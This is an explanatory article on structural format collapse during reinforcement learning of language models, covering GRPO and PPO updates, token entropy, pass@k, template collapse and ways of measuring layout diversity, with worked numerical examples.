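# Structural format collapse under reinforcement learning and how to detect it early

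## What reinforcement learning changes in a language model's answers

Structural format collapse is the narrowing of a language model's answers to one layout, or very few, during reinforcement learning. In this training, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to improve models at mathematics and programming, and to make chat assistants respond in ways people prefer. The scores mostly measure whether an answer is right or well liked, but the layout can change too. Engineers usually check for narrowing by tracking the model's average uncertainty about its next word, which may hardly change when the layout does.

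*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on text that contained three formats for answering simple math problems: a Python function that opens with a copy of the question and returns the result, a snippet of Python between tags followed by a closing sentence, and ordinary prose with the final number in a box. One of the models used all three formats before reinforcement learning, but afterwards it wrote practically every answer as a Python function. The reward depended only on the final number. For a problem in which Martha has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys 20 more, an answer of 29 would earn the same reward in any of the three formats.

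Each layout here is a template, a recurring arrangement that different content can fill. The arrangement includes how a response opens and closes, the order of its parts, its headings, and whether it uses code or prose.

### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, including their templates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method in the steps below, started from a model fine-tuned this way. Some teams skip this stage. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, did so for their R1-Zero model because they hypothesized that human-written reasoning patterns would limit what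 the model could discover.

In each training step, the policy samples a group of responses, called rollouts, for every prompt in a batch. R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each, and DeepSeekMath sampled 64 rollouts per question.

Every rollout then gets a reward. A verifiable reward comes from checking the answer. Zhao and colleagues gave 1 if it matched the known solution and 0 if it did not. Poems and advice can't be checked this way, so developers use a reward model, a second model trained to score responses as human raters would. It learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. For R1's helpfulness reward, Guo and colleagues had another language model do the marking, and kept 66,000 pairs. Some rewards depend directly on layout. R1-Zero got part of its reward for putting its reasoning between designated tags, so some uniformity was intended.

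The next quantity is the advantage, which says how much better a rollout did than its neighbours. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method from DeepSeekMath, computes it as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i. Suppose the policy answers the crayon question eight times, five times with a function and three times in prose, and gets six answers right. The mean reward is 0.75. The variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which makes the standard deviation 0.433. (This divides by the group size, as *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) does.)

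| Layout | Answer | Rollouts | Reward each | Advantage each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python function | 29 | 4 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Python function | 38 | 1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Prose | 29 | 2 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Prose | 19 | 1 | 0 | −1.73 |

The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. When the reward judges only the outcome, GRPO gives every token of a rollout (a token is a word or piece of a word) the same advantage. The words that open a Python function therefore share the credit for the arithmetic that follows. If we sum the advantages in the table by layout, ignoring any weighting by length, the functions total 4 × 0.58 − 1.73 = +0.58 and the prose answers total 2 × 0.58 − 1.73 = −0.58. This step nudges the policy towards functions because four of the five functions succeeded, against two of the three prose answers, a difference that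 reflects chance as much as merit in samples this small.

If all eight answers had been right, or all eight wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero. Such a set of rollouts is called a zero-signal group, and GRPO learns nothing from it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the update depends only on the spread of rewards within a group, however many rollouts were wrong.

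Clipping is one of two devices that restrain the update. It compares a response's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that sampled it. Zhao and colleagues' runs allowed a difference of 20% in either direction, so once a well-rewarded token is 1.2 times as likely as it was when sampled, raising its probability further brings no more gain from that batch.

The other is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. DeepSeekMath estimates it for each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. If the two probabilities are equal, the estimate is zero. If the reference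 model would pick a token 40% of the time and the policy now picks it 80% of the time, q is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. Multiplying by the coefficient, 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 in R1-Zero, gives a penalty of 0.008 or 0.0002, which is small compared with advantages of 0.58 and 1.73. R1-Zero's training run also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so over a long run the reference model changed along with the policy.

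### Token entropy and pass@k

Two numbers turn up in nearly every study of narrowing. Token entropy is the average uncertainty of the policy about the next token. At position t of a response it is

Hₜ = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the probability that the policy gives to token a, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual way to turn this into one figure for a model, which is to average over the positions in each response and then over responses and prompts.

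With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 95-to-5 choice has about 0.20. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. For a two-token choice, that is a change from roughly 95-to-5 to nearly 99-to-1. These figures are averages, and individual tokens vary widely, since most tokens in a response are close to forced and only a few involve a real choice.

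Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response is independently correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A question that the policy answers correctly only one time in twenty has a pass@64 of about 96%.

Comparing pass@1 with pass@k can reveal narrowing that accuracy alone doesn't show. Suppose one model answers each of two questions correctly half the time, while another always gets the first right and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 64 the first model scores practically 100% and the second still scores 50%. Something similar seems to happen in training. DeepSeekMath found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the majority answer among many samples without improving pass@k, and concluded that training had mostly made the model more consistent at answers it could already reach. In one run, Zhao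 and colleagues saw majority accuracy over 64 samples rise by about five percentage points while pass@64 fell slightly towards the end.

*PrAg-PO* (2026) describes token entropy as a measure of local uncertainty, whereas diversity is a property of whole sequences. Pass@k measures only whether at least one answer was correct, so neither metric measures layout.

### Four levels at which answers vary

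"Diversity" covers several things in this literature, and much apparent disagreement between papers comes from measuring different ones. Four levels are worth keeping apart, and the crayon question has all of them:

- Wording: "Martha now has 29 crayons" or "That leaves her with 29."
- Layout: a Python function, a numbered list or a paragraph.
- Solution strategy: halve 18 and add 20, or add 18 and 20 and take away 9.
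- Meaning: what the response finally asserts, which here is 29 or some other number. For an open question it would be the idea, the recommendation or the plot.

Format collapse is a change at the level of layout. It may or may not bring the other levels with it.

Variety of structure and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. They measured structure by comparing the programs' syntax trees with variable names standardised, so a loop and a recursion count as different, but the same loop with different variable names does not. To measure meaning, they ran the programs on the same test inputs and counted two as different if their outputs differed. Programs that crashed did not add to the variety score.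 Compared with models that had only supervised fine-tuning, models trained with reinforcement learning had much less variety of structure (an effect size of −2.43, where 0.8 counts as large) and much more variety of working behaviour (+2.49).

The second figure rose largely because more of the programs ran. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at working programs, the models that had been through reinforcement learning or similar preference training generally produced more duplicates. The result therefore does not show that reinforcement learning widens a model's range of ideas. But a user asking for 32 working programs could still get more distinct behaviours from fewer structures, and measuring structure alone would have wrongly indicated that behaviour had become less varied.

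Reinforcement learning sometimes also narrows the range of meanings in a model's answers. *BODHI* (2026) took 200 partly finished solutions, sampled 128 continuations of each and had a language model group the continuations by meaning. For the same number of samples, continuations from the models trained with reinforcement learning varied less in meaning.

### Neighbouring kinds of collapse

Format collapse has several neighbours with similar names.

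- Format collapse: the policy comes to use one template, or very few, where it used several before training.
- Entropy collapse: token entropy falls to a very low level during training, which means, as *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains, that probability has concentrated on a small set of tokens.
- Mode collapse: a generative model loses much of the variety of its outputs, at any level, and for language models the term usually refers to the loss that follows training on human preferences.
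- Template collapse: this is the term that Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, gave to reasoning that varies in wording but no longer depends on the prompt.
- Model collapse: a model degrades because its training text came from earlier models, typically losing the rarer kinds of content.

Format collapse and template collapse are the easiest pair to confuse because both involve templates. A policy that answers every arithmetic question with the same kind of Python function, but fills in the right quantities each time, has undergone format collapse but not template collapse, because its answers still depend on the question. In template collapse, the reasoning for the crayon question would work equally well for a question about trains, even if the policy phrased it in many different ways.

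### When a single template matters

Whether a single template is a problem depends on the task. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that this is true of variation in model outputs generally, and that when a question has one correct answer, outputs should agree in substance but can differ in form. For example, if someone wants to know how many crayons Martha has, a model that always replies in code can still give them what they need.

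A uniform layout can also be an advantage. The program that checks answers for a verifiable reward has to find the final answer, so Guo and colleagues required it in a fixed place, such as a box. Other software that reads a model's output must find the answer too. The favoured layout may also be the one in which the model makes the fewest mistakes, as it was in most of Zhao and colleagues' runs.

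Training can settle on a layout in which the model is less accurate, as it did in some of these cases. Narrowing can also hurt performance on hard problems. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small models before and after reinforcement learning and grouped them by final answer. The variety of answers dropped at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original model almost never got right. On those questions, the trained model often concentrated on wrong answers, which made correct ones even rarer. This is narrowing of meaning rather than layout, but the two are connected when a problem can be solved with one approach but not another. A policy that writes only short Python functions will not produce a proof in prose, and if all its rollouts fail, they form a zero-signal group from which GRPO cannot learn.

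The loss is more direct in open-ended work. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, lists prose that all sounds the same and models that steer unrhymed poems towards rhyme. It adds that raising the sampling temperature, which normally makes outputs more varied, stops helping. The damage is hard to notice in casual use because each answer looks fine by itself and the sameness appears only across many answers.

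One request can involve several of these cases. In Dhingra's example, a person asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The reply should be consistent about drug interactions and dangerous doses but cover a wide range of treatments.

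## Experiments in which training settles on one format

The most detailed evidence of format collapse comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained their models from scratch so that they could choose the formats in the pretraining data and their proportions. Results from published models are harder to interpret. Many researchers run reinforcement learning on the Qwen models, for example, but Qwen's developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in their pretraining data. If a Qwen model starts to write more code during reinforcement learning, outsiders can't tell whether it is returning to a format that was common in its pretraining data or learning a new one.

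### Three formats with known origins

They built models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Almost every model read the same mathematical documents and code, plus solved problems from one or more public datasets. Three of these datasets have formats that a simple text search can tell apart:

| Dataset | Solved problems | Written by | Format | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | Python function | The function always has the same name |
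| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral-8x7B | Python snippet, then a sentence | Tags around the code |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama 3.1 405B | Prose with a boxed answer | Neither kind of code appears |

Zhao and colleagues included the solved problems in pretraining as plain text, then applied reinforcement learning without a fine-tuning stage in between. The questions for reinforcement learning came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Most runs used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO derives. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean reward. The researchers graded answers written in code by running the code, so a model was not penalized for leaving its answer in a function.

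### Convergence within the first epoch

In the 150-million-parameter model that had learned all three formats, functions took over within the first of ten epochs (passes through the training questions). GSM8K has about 7,500 training questions, so at eight rollouts per question the change took at most about 60,000 rollouts. Pass@1 also made its largest gain in that epoch. Pass@64 fell slightly, but only towards the end of training, long after the other formats had disappeared, so it would have been a poor early warning.

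When a policy switches to one format, the switch alone can raise its accuracy. Suppose a policy writes 30% of its answers as functions, half of them correct, and 70% as snippets, a fifth of them correct. Its overall accuracy is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 29%. If it moves entirely to functions and learns nothing else, accuracy rises to 50%. An engineer who watched only the accuracy curve could mistake this rise for better problem solving.

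The switch explains only part of the improvement in these experiments. One 150-million-parameter model was trained only on TinyGSM before PPO, so it had no other format to switch from, yet PPO still made it more accurate. The 1-billion-parameter models gained between 4 and 10 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, after reinforcement learning on GSM8K alone. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to classify the mistakes that training had corrected. For most models, misread questions and faulty algebra or logic were the most common kinds.

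A stronger KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, preserved some variety of format in the PPO run. Functions still dominated, but some prose answers survived. Pass@1 ended at about the same level, and pass@64 held steady. Removing the penalty gave much the same result as 0.001, which suggests that the default setting did little to preserve the other formats.

Under GRPO, the higher coefficient didn't prevent functions from becoming the dominant format. Zhao and colleagues think this is because their PPO runs subtracted the penalty from the reward, while their GRPO runs added it to the loss, the quantity that the update minimises. A coefficient that preserves several formats in one training setup may therefore fail to do so in another.

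GRPO was also less stable. In the run with all three formats, the policy first moved towards prose and then switched abruptly to functions. Accuracy dropped during the switch and recovered afterwards. Someone checking the formats early in that run would have seen prose becoming more common and wrongly predicted that training would settle on it.

Expert iteration narrowed the formats much less. The model samples 64 answers to each question, and the researchers discard the wrong ones and fine-tune on the rest. Over three rounds, the share of answers written as functions grew only modestly. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the mix of formats persisted because each round restarted from the original pretrained model. Expert iteration also produced lower accuracy. A model pretrained on TinyGSM eight times reached 60% on GSM8K with PPO, but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

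### Which format takes over

Two simple guesses are that the most common format wins, or that the most accurate one does. Three of the PPO runs show that neither rule is reliable:

| Run | Format that took over | Most common at the start? | Most accurate at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and 4 passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Functions | No (28%, against 62% for snippets) | Yes |
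| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and 8 passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Snippets | Yes | No |
| 1 billion parameters, all three datasets | Prose | No, it was the rarest | No |

In the first run, functions started with less than half the snippets' share but overtook them within an epoch. In this favourable case, reinforcement learning finds the better format even though the model seldom uses it at first. Most of the 150-million-parameter runs ended with functions, which were usually the most accurate format at that size.

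The second run differed only in that the model had read the OpenMathInstruct1 problems eight times instead of four. The starting shares were similar, and functions were again the more accurate format. This time the policy moved almost entirely to snippets. Accuracy fell near the end of training and finished lower than in the first run. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of reinforcement learning. When they repeated the pair of runs with GRPO, the same two formats became dominant, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one run. With GRPO, the accuracy of the model that settled on snippets collapsed and never recovered.

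In this pair of runs, measuring each template's share and accuracy before training would not have predicted which template the model settled on. The extra passes over the snippets must have changed something else about the model. How a leading template gains more ground is a separate question, but these runs rule out the explanation that the most accurate template simply wins.

The format also depended on model size. With the same mixture, the 150-million-parameter model settled on functions and the 1-billion-parameter model settled on prose, even though functions were the larger model's most accurate format when training began. When the mixture contained TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 but no prose dataset, the larger model settled on snippets. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to reach correct answers in prose, whereas the smaller one relied on simpler, more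 predictable code.

If so, prose may have been a good choice in the long run. Training can improve some formats more than others, so the most accurate format at the start may not be the most accurate at the end. A 1-billion-parameter model that had learned both functions and prose finished ahead of one that had learned only functions. But this comparison is indirect because the two models had read different data. Nobody restricted the first model to functions throughout training to compare the results.

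### Narrowing inside the winning format

A model's outputs can keep getting more uniform after only one format is left. Zhao and colleagues tracked several details of the functions written by the model pretrained only on TinyGSM during PPO. TinyGSM functions repeat the question in a docstring, a note at the top of the function, and have no comments in the code below it. The model followed both conventions more consistently as training went on. It also went from using two kinds of quotation mark around the docstring to using only one.

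Accuracy rose at the same time, and some of these habits may have helped. For example, copying the question could make it easier for a small model to use the right numbers. The choice of quotation mark seems less likely to have mattered. A count of the three main formats would have shown no change, since every answer during this run was a function.

### Filler, self-edits and stories

Experiments from 2026 found similar narrowing in choices that have little to do with Python or prose. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained Qwen3-235B, the largest model in these experiments, to write filler before its answers. The filler was a sequence that contained no information about the question, such as a list of animals or the digits of pi. Each prompt included ten worked examples, with filler drawn evenly from 17 types, and the model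 then wrote its own filler. Only the answer tokens received an advantage, so the training never directly rewarded any kind of filler.

On four-digit multiplication, the model settled on three kinds of filler (the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits) after about 30 steps. On problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, it also dropped several kinds early, but the shares of the rest were still shifting late in training. Before training and without filler, the model solved about 70% of the multiplication problems but only 11% of the nested arithmetic problems, which may partly explain the difference. The choice of filler hardly affected the results on either task. On multiplication, writing filler improved pass@8 by about one percentage point. Baherwani and colleagues thus found rapid narrowing in a large model, but the policy kept three options instead of one, and the narrowing was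 in a part of the response that matters much less than its overall layout.

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to design its own training material. In each round, the model wrote five templates, each an instruction for turning a passage into text for fine-tuning. The researchers applied the templates to 50 passages, fine-tuned a copy of the model on each result, and tested whether the copy could answer questions about the passage without seeing it. They then fine-tuned the model to imitate the two best templates for each passage.

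The five templates quickly became more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, their average similarity in wording rose from 0.79 in the first round to about 0.92 in the third. By iteration 4, after four updates, many of them specified the same mixture of metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes. In a second version, the model also had access to the two best and two worst templates so far. Similarity rose even further, from 0.81 to 0.98, although this record might have been expected to help the model explore.

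Convergence did not lead to the best template here either. On passages outside the training set, the first version ended with 29% of the questions right, while a human-written template that asked the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways scored 50% before any training. The second version reached 45%, then fell to 37% as its templates became more alike. Cheong and colleagues trained the model to imitate the winning templates. They expect this to narrow a model's output more than PPO or GRPO would, because it is a harsher form of selection than the gradual shift in probability under those methods.

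Expert iteration also trains a model to imitate successful answers, but it preserved most of the formats in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. They restarted from the original model in every round, while Cheong and colleagues continued from the latest one. This fits the suspicion that restarting protects variety, although the models and tasks also differed.

Narrowing is harder to track in stories, which have no correct answer and no fixed markers. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* classified stories by type of opening and emotional arc, and found that models lost variety in both, even with training methods designed to preserve diversity. Researchers usually judge those methods by variety in wording or by distances between embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's content. A method can apparently do well on such measures while more and more stories begin the same way.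 The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training amplifies preferences hidden in the reward, so a slight preference for one kind of opening grows into a strong one.

It is often unclear how much of the narrowing in fiction comes from reinforcement learning. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) points out that the few studies of creative writing typically compare a base model with one finished model, so they don't show what each training stage contributes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), however, found that a model trained with reinforcement learning alone kept about 100% of its base model's diversity on story prompts. That model's rewards did not cover creative writing. The study also measured diversity only in wording and meaning, so the model's story openings could still have become more uniform.

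### Partial shifts in released models

Results are more mixed for models that other researchers use. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and compared its answers on the 500 problems in MATH-500 before and after training. Before training, the model wrote Python as part of its reasoning on 325 problems, although it could not run the code. With correct rewards, the share of answers containing code rose sharply and then declined. After 150 steps, the model used code on 237 problems and prose on the other 263.

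Both formats survived. The model switched from code to prose on 160 problems, where its accuracy rose from 58% to 78%, and from prose to code on 72, where it rose from 28% to 78%. A sharp early move towards one format can therefore reverse as training continues. The figures come from one answer per problem, so they don't show whether the model still varied its format when it answered the same question repeatedly.

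The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B is a clearer case of training shifting a model from a common format to a more accurate one. Before training, it used code in 92% of its answers, but was right 40% of the time with code and 62% without. Correct rewards moved it towards prose. Problems on which it switched from code to prose accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, averaged over the rewards that changed the model's approach. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that the same model wrote less code on logic puzzles when the rewards were correct.

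*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also reports that the most successful reasoning patterns were more common in a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning than in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The reinforcement learning started from the base model, so part of the difference may come from instruction tuning.

A smaller change of layout can affect test scores. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using tests from other subjects. Among outputs with a readable answer, the share containing an answer box rose from 27% to 58%. Many scoring programs read only the box, or read it first. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests disappeared when Lyu used a program that could also read answers in the text. For a 32-billion-parameter pair with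 a different training recipe, hardly any of the gain disappeared.

The evidence that one format can take over completely comes mainly from small models that had learned two or three formats from mathematical text. It shows that correct rewards can eliminate usable formats within an epoch and leave a worse one in place, but not how often this happens in a large assistant that can use hundreds of layouts.

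The counting method is also hard to apply to chat assistants, because most of their answers would fall into a single category. Zhao and colleagues could identify a function by searching for its name, but they labelled every answer without recognisable code "Text". A numbered derivation and a one-line reply would both have received that label, so the prose answers could have become more uniform without any change in the figures.

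## Why token entropy can miss the change

Zhao and colleagues could see Python functions become the dominant format because they counted the formats. A team that tracks only token entropy may see much the same graph before and after the change, partly because the choice of template accounts for a very small share of the total uncertainty in a long response. Token entropy also doesn't measure whether answers to different prompts differ from one another, and a policy can lose that variety too.

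### Losing three templates out of four

For a single prompt, let Y be a response and S its template. The rule for labelling templates can be as simple as a text search, as long as it gives every response exactly one label.

There are two ways to add up the uncertainty about a response and its label. Starting with the response gives H(Y), and the label then adds nothing because the text already settles it. Starting with the label gives H(S), and what remains is H(Y|S), the average uncertainty about the response once the template is known. Both routes must reach the same total:

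H(Y) = H(S) + H(Y|S)

The structural entropy, H(S), is the Shannon entropy of the distribution of templates among sampled responses, given a stated way of labelling responses by template. It equals −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of responses with template s. H(Y|S) measures the remaining variation, such as the wording and the order of steps within a layout.

H(Y) also equals the expected sum of the token entropies along the response, which is how it connects to the usual monitor. Suppose responses are 300 tokens long and average 0.5 nats per token (a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). H(Y) is then 150 nats. If the policy uses four templates equally often, H(S) is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Now suppose training eliminates three of the four templates and changes nothing else:

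| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Structural entropy, H(S) | 1.39 | 0 |
| Entropy within templates, H(Y\|S) | 148.61 | 148.61 |
| Total, H(Y) | 150 | 148.61 |
| Average per token | 0.500 | 0.495 |

Structural entropy has fallen to zero, but average token entropy has dropped by only 0.9%, compared with 63% for the search agent in *What Broke & Why*. More varied wording that added 0.005 nats per token would cancel the drop.

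The size of the effect depends mostly on response length. The same loss would remove about 9% of the total entropy with 30-token answers, which someone might notice, but less than 0.1% with 3,000 tokens of reasoning. The number of templates lost matters less, because entropy grows only with the logarithm of the number of templates. Going from a hundred equally common templates to one would remove 4.6 nats, or about 3% of the 150-nat total.

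This example assumes that the surviving template leaves as much room for variation as the ones that disappeared, which is often false. If a policy writes code half the time, at 0.2 nats per token, and prose half the time, at 0.6, its average is about 0.4. That average falls to 0.2 if the policy moves entirely to code and rises to 0.6 if it moves entirely to prose. The policy loses one of its two formats in both cases, but an engineer watching for a fall in entropy would mistake the rise in the second case for a good sign.

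Token entropy can also fall while every template remains in use. In the original example, if the entropy within each template halved, the average would drop to about 0.25 nats per token, but structural entropy would still be 1.39 nats.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) applies a similar split to mathematical solutions. It considers only responses that reach the right answer by valid reasoning, and divides their entropy into the entropy of the solution strategies and the entropy of the ways of writing out each strategy. It also points out that total entropy can fall either because the policy has stopped making mistakes while keeping all its correct strategies, or because it has lost some correct strategies, so a fall alone doesn't show whether the change is good or bad.

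### A choice made in a few tokens

If each of the four templates opens with a different word, the first token determines the template, so the entire 1.39-nat loss occurs at that position and entropy at the other 299 positions stays the same. A plot of the first token's entropy alone would show a steep fall, but averaging over all 300 positions makes it almost invisible.

*DyJR* (2026), which studies how to preserve diversity during reinforcement learning, uses such openings. In a task where a model turns questions into database queries, it sets up several families of reasoning, each marked by its own prefix. It then draws 32 responses per question and counts the distinct prefixes, on the grounds that token entropy can't distinguish a change in reasoning from a change in wording.

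Other layout features are set later in the response. A policy may choose whether to add a heading halfway through or a summary at the end only when it reaches that point. A monitor that covers only the opening would miss those choices.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) and *DLER* (2025) both found that only a small fraction of the tokens in a model's reasoning have high entropy. *DLER* examined three 7-billion-parameter models, and these tokens had become noticeably rarer in one that other researchers had trained to reason more briefly. *DLER* takes this as a sign that the model explores less, because high-entropy tokens tend to start new steps of reasoning.

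Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) argue in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch* that the loss of entropy in training also begins at a few positions. In their explanation, when the policy samples a token with probability p and the response earns a positive advantage, the GRPO update raises that token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to 1 − p. But the policy samples the token only a fraction p of the time, so the expected increase is proportional to p(1 − p).

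This quantity peaks at 0.25, when p is one half, and is close to zero for tokens the policy almost always or almost never picks. A token with probability 0.5 gets about 25 times the expected push of one with probability 0.99. Training therefore has the greatest effect where the policy is still undecided, and positive advantages make the policy more certain there. Jang and colleagues conclude that entropy collapse comes from premature overconfidence at a small number of decision points.

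They tested this with a KL penalty that covered only 5% of the tokens in each batch. Every run penalized the same share of tokens, and only the rule for choosing them differed. One of the rules, called SCOPE, ranks tokens by p(1 − p) multiplied by the advantage, ignoring tokens whose advantage is negative. For Qwen2.5-7B, trained with verifiable rewards on 7,500 mathematics problems, the results were:

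| Tokens under the KL penalty | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Reduction in the share of high-entropy tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random, outside the most uncertain 20% | 69.0% | 25% |
| Random, from the whole response | 70.9% | 22% |
| Random, among the most uncertain 20% | 72.3% | 16% |
| Random, among the most uncertain 20% with positive advantage | 74.7% | 13% |
| Highest SCOPE score | 77.3% | 12% |

The runs in the bottom two rows preserved nearly the same share of high-entropy tokens, but their accuracy differed by 2.6 percentage points. Jang and colleagues interpret results like these to mean that where a policy stays uncertain matters more than how uncertain it is overall. If they are right, averaging entropy over all tokens discards the more useful information.

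The choice of template fits Jang and colleagues' description of a decision point. It is unsettled before training, comes up in every rollout, and shares the credit for whatever follows. With four equally common openings, each has a p(1 − p) of 0.19, which is 19 times the figure for a token with probability 0.99. But this is an inference, because they chose tokens by their score, not by their position or effect on layout. The score also omits the term of their formula that reflects whether picking a token changes how well the response turns out, because they could not compute it during training. They also tested only mathematics.

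High average entropy can also make a policy look more diverse when its output has degraded. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model trained with a strong entropy bonus. Before training, the model wrote coherent solutions, with low entropy at most positions and higher entropy at some. Afterwards, nearly every token had high entropy, and the text was largely meaningless.

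### Answers that no longer depend on the prompt

Token entropy is measured for each prompt separately and then averaged, so it doesn't compare responses to different prompts. Wang and colleagues focused on this gap in *RAGEN-2*. They trained agents, which are models that act over several turns in an environment such as a puzzle or a simulated online shop, and studied the reasoning the model writes before each action.

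Let X be everything in the model's context just before it reasons, and Z the reasoning it then writes. The total variety of reasoning across all prompts splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z|X) is the variety of reasoning for the same prompt, which is what token entropy estimates. I(X;Z) is the mutual information between prompt and reasoning, or how much the reasoning tells you about which prompt produced it. Each of the two can be high or low, and Wang and colleagues name the four combinations:

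| Regime | Variety for one prompt, H(Z\|X) | Dependence on the prompt, I(X;Z) | Reasoning about the crayon problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | High | High | Several different routes, all about crayons |
| Template collapse | High | Low | Many phrasings of "identify the quantities and combine them" |
| Compressed reasoning | Low | High | The same few lines about 18, 9 and 20 every time |
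| Low-entropy collapse | Low | Low | The same stock sentence, for this problem and every other |

Token entropy is high in the top two rows, so it can't distinguish a healthy policy from template collapse. In *RAGEN-2*'s unfiltered training runs, I(X;Z) declined while H(Z|X) stayed high. A team watching only for a drop in entropy would have had no reason to intervene.

Partial drift towards stock phrases also reduces mutual information. Wang and colleagues prove that if a share α of the reasoning comes from a source that ignores the prompt, mutual information falls to at most 1 − α of its former value. A policy that produces boilerplate 30% of the time therefore keeps at most 70% of its mutual information.

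### Scoring each trace under every prompt

Nobody can compute I(X;Z) exactly for long texts, because there are far too many possible responses. Wang and colleagues estimate it from the rollouts that training already produces. Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier account of the same work, describe the idea as a search: each piece of reasoning is a query, and the search should return the prompt it came from. The steps are:

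1. Take a batch of P prompts with several reasoning traces for each.
2. Compute how likely the model would be to write each trace under every prompt in the batch, including those that did not produce it.
3. For each trace, find the prompt under which it is most likely. Retrieval accuracy is the share of traces for which this is the true source.
4. For each trace, also take its log-likelihood under the true source (the matched score) and subtract the logarithm of its average likelihood over all P prompts (the marginal score). The mean of these differences estimates mutual information.

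If the reasoning ignores the prompt, a trace is about equally likely given any prompt in the batch. Retrieval accuracy then falls to chance, which is 1/P for a batch of P prompts (12.5% for 8 prompts and 1.6% for 64), and the difference between the matched and marginal scores goes to zero.

This invented batch has three prompts, with one trace for each. The middle columns show the log-likelihood of the whole trace, so values closer to zero mean a more likely trace.

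| Source and gist of the trace | Under the crayon prompt | Under the train prompt | Under the bakery prompt | Best match | Matched minus marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crayons: halve 18, then add 20 | −6 | −16 | −15 | Crayons | 1.10 |
| Train: multiply 60 km/h by 2 hours | −17 | −7 | −16 | Train | 1.10 |
| Bakery: find the numbers and work out the answer | −10.0 | −9.8 | −10.1 | Train | −0.14 |

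For the crayon trace, the average likelihood is (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁶ + e⁻¹⁵)/3. The last two terms are negligible, so the marginal score is −6 − ln 3, or −7.10, and the difference is 1.10. The bakery trace could have come from any of the three prompts, and it fits the train prompt slightly better than its own. Retrieval accuracy is two out of three, compared with one out of three for guessing, and the mean difference is 0.69 nats. If all three traces had been as generic as the bakery trace, the mean would have been close to zero.

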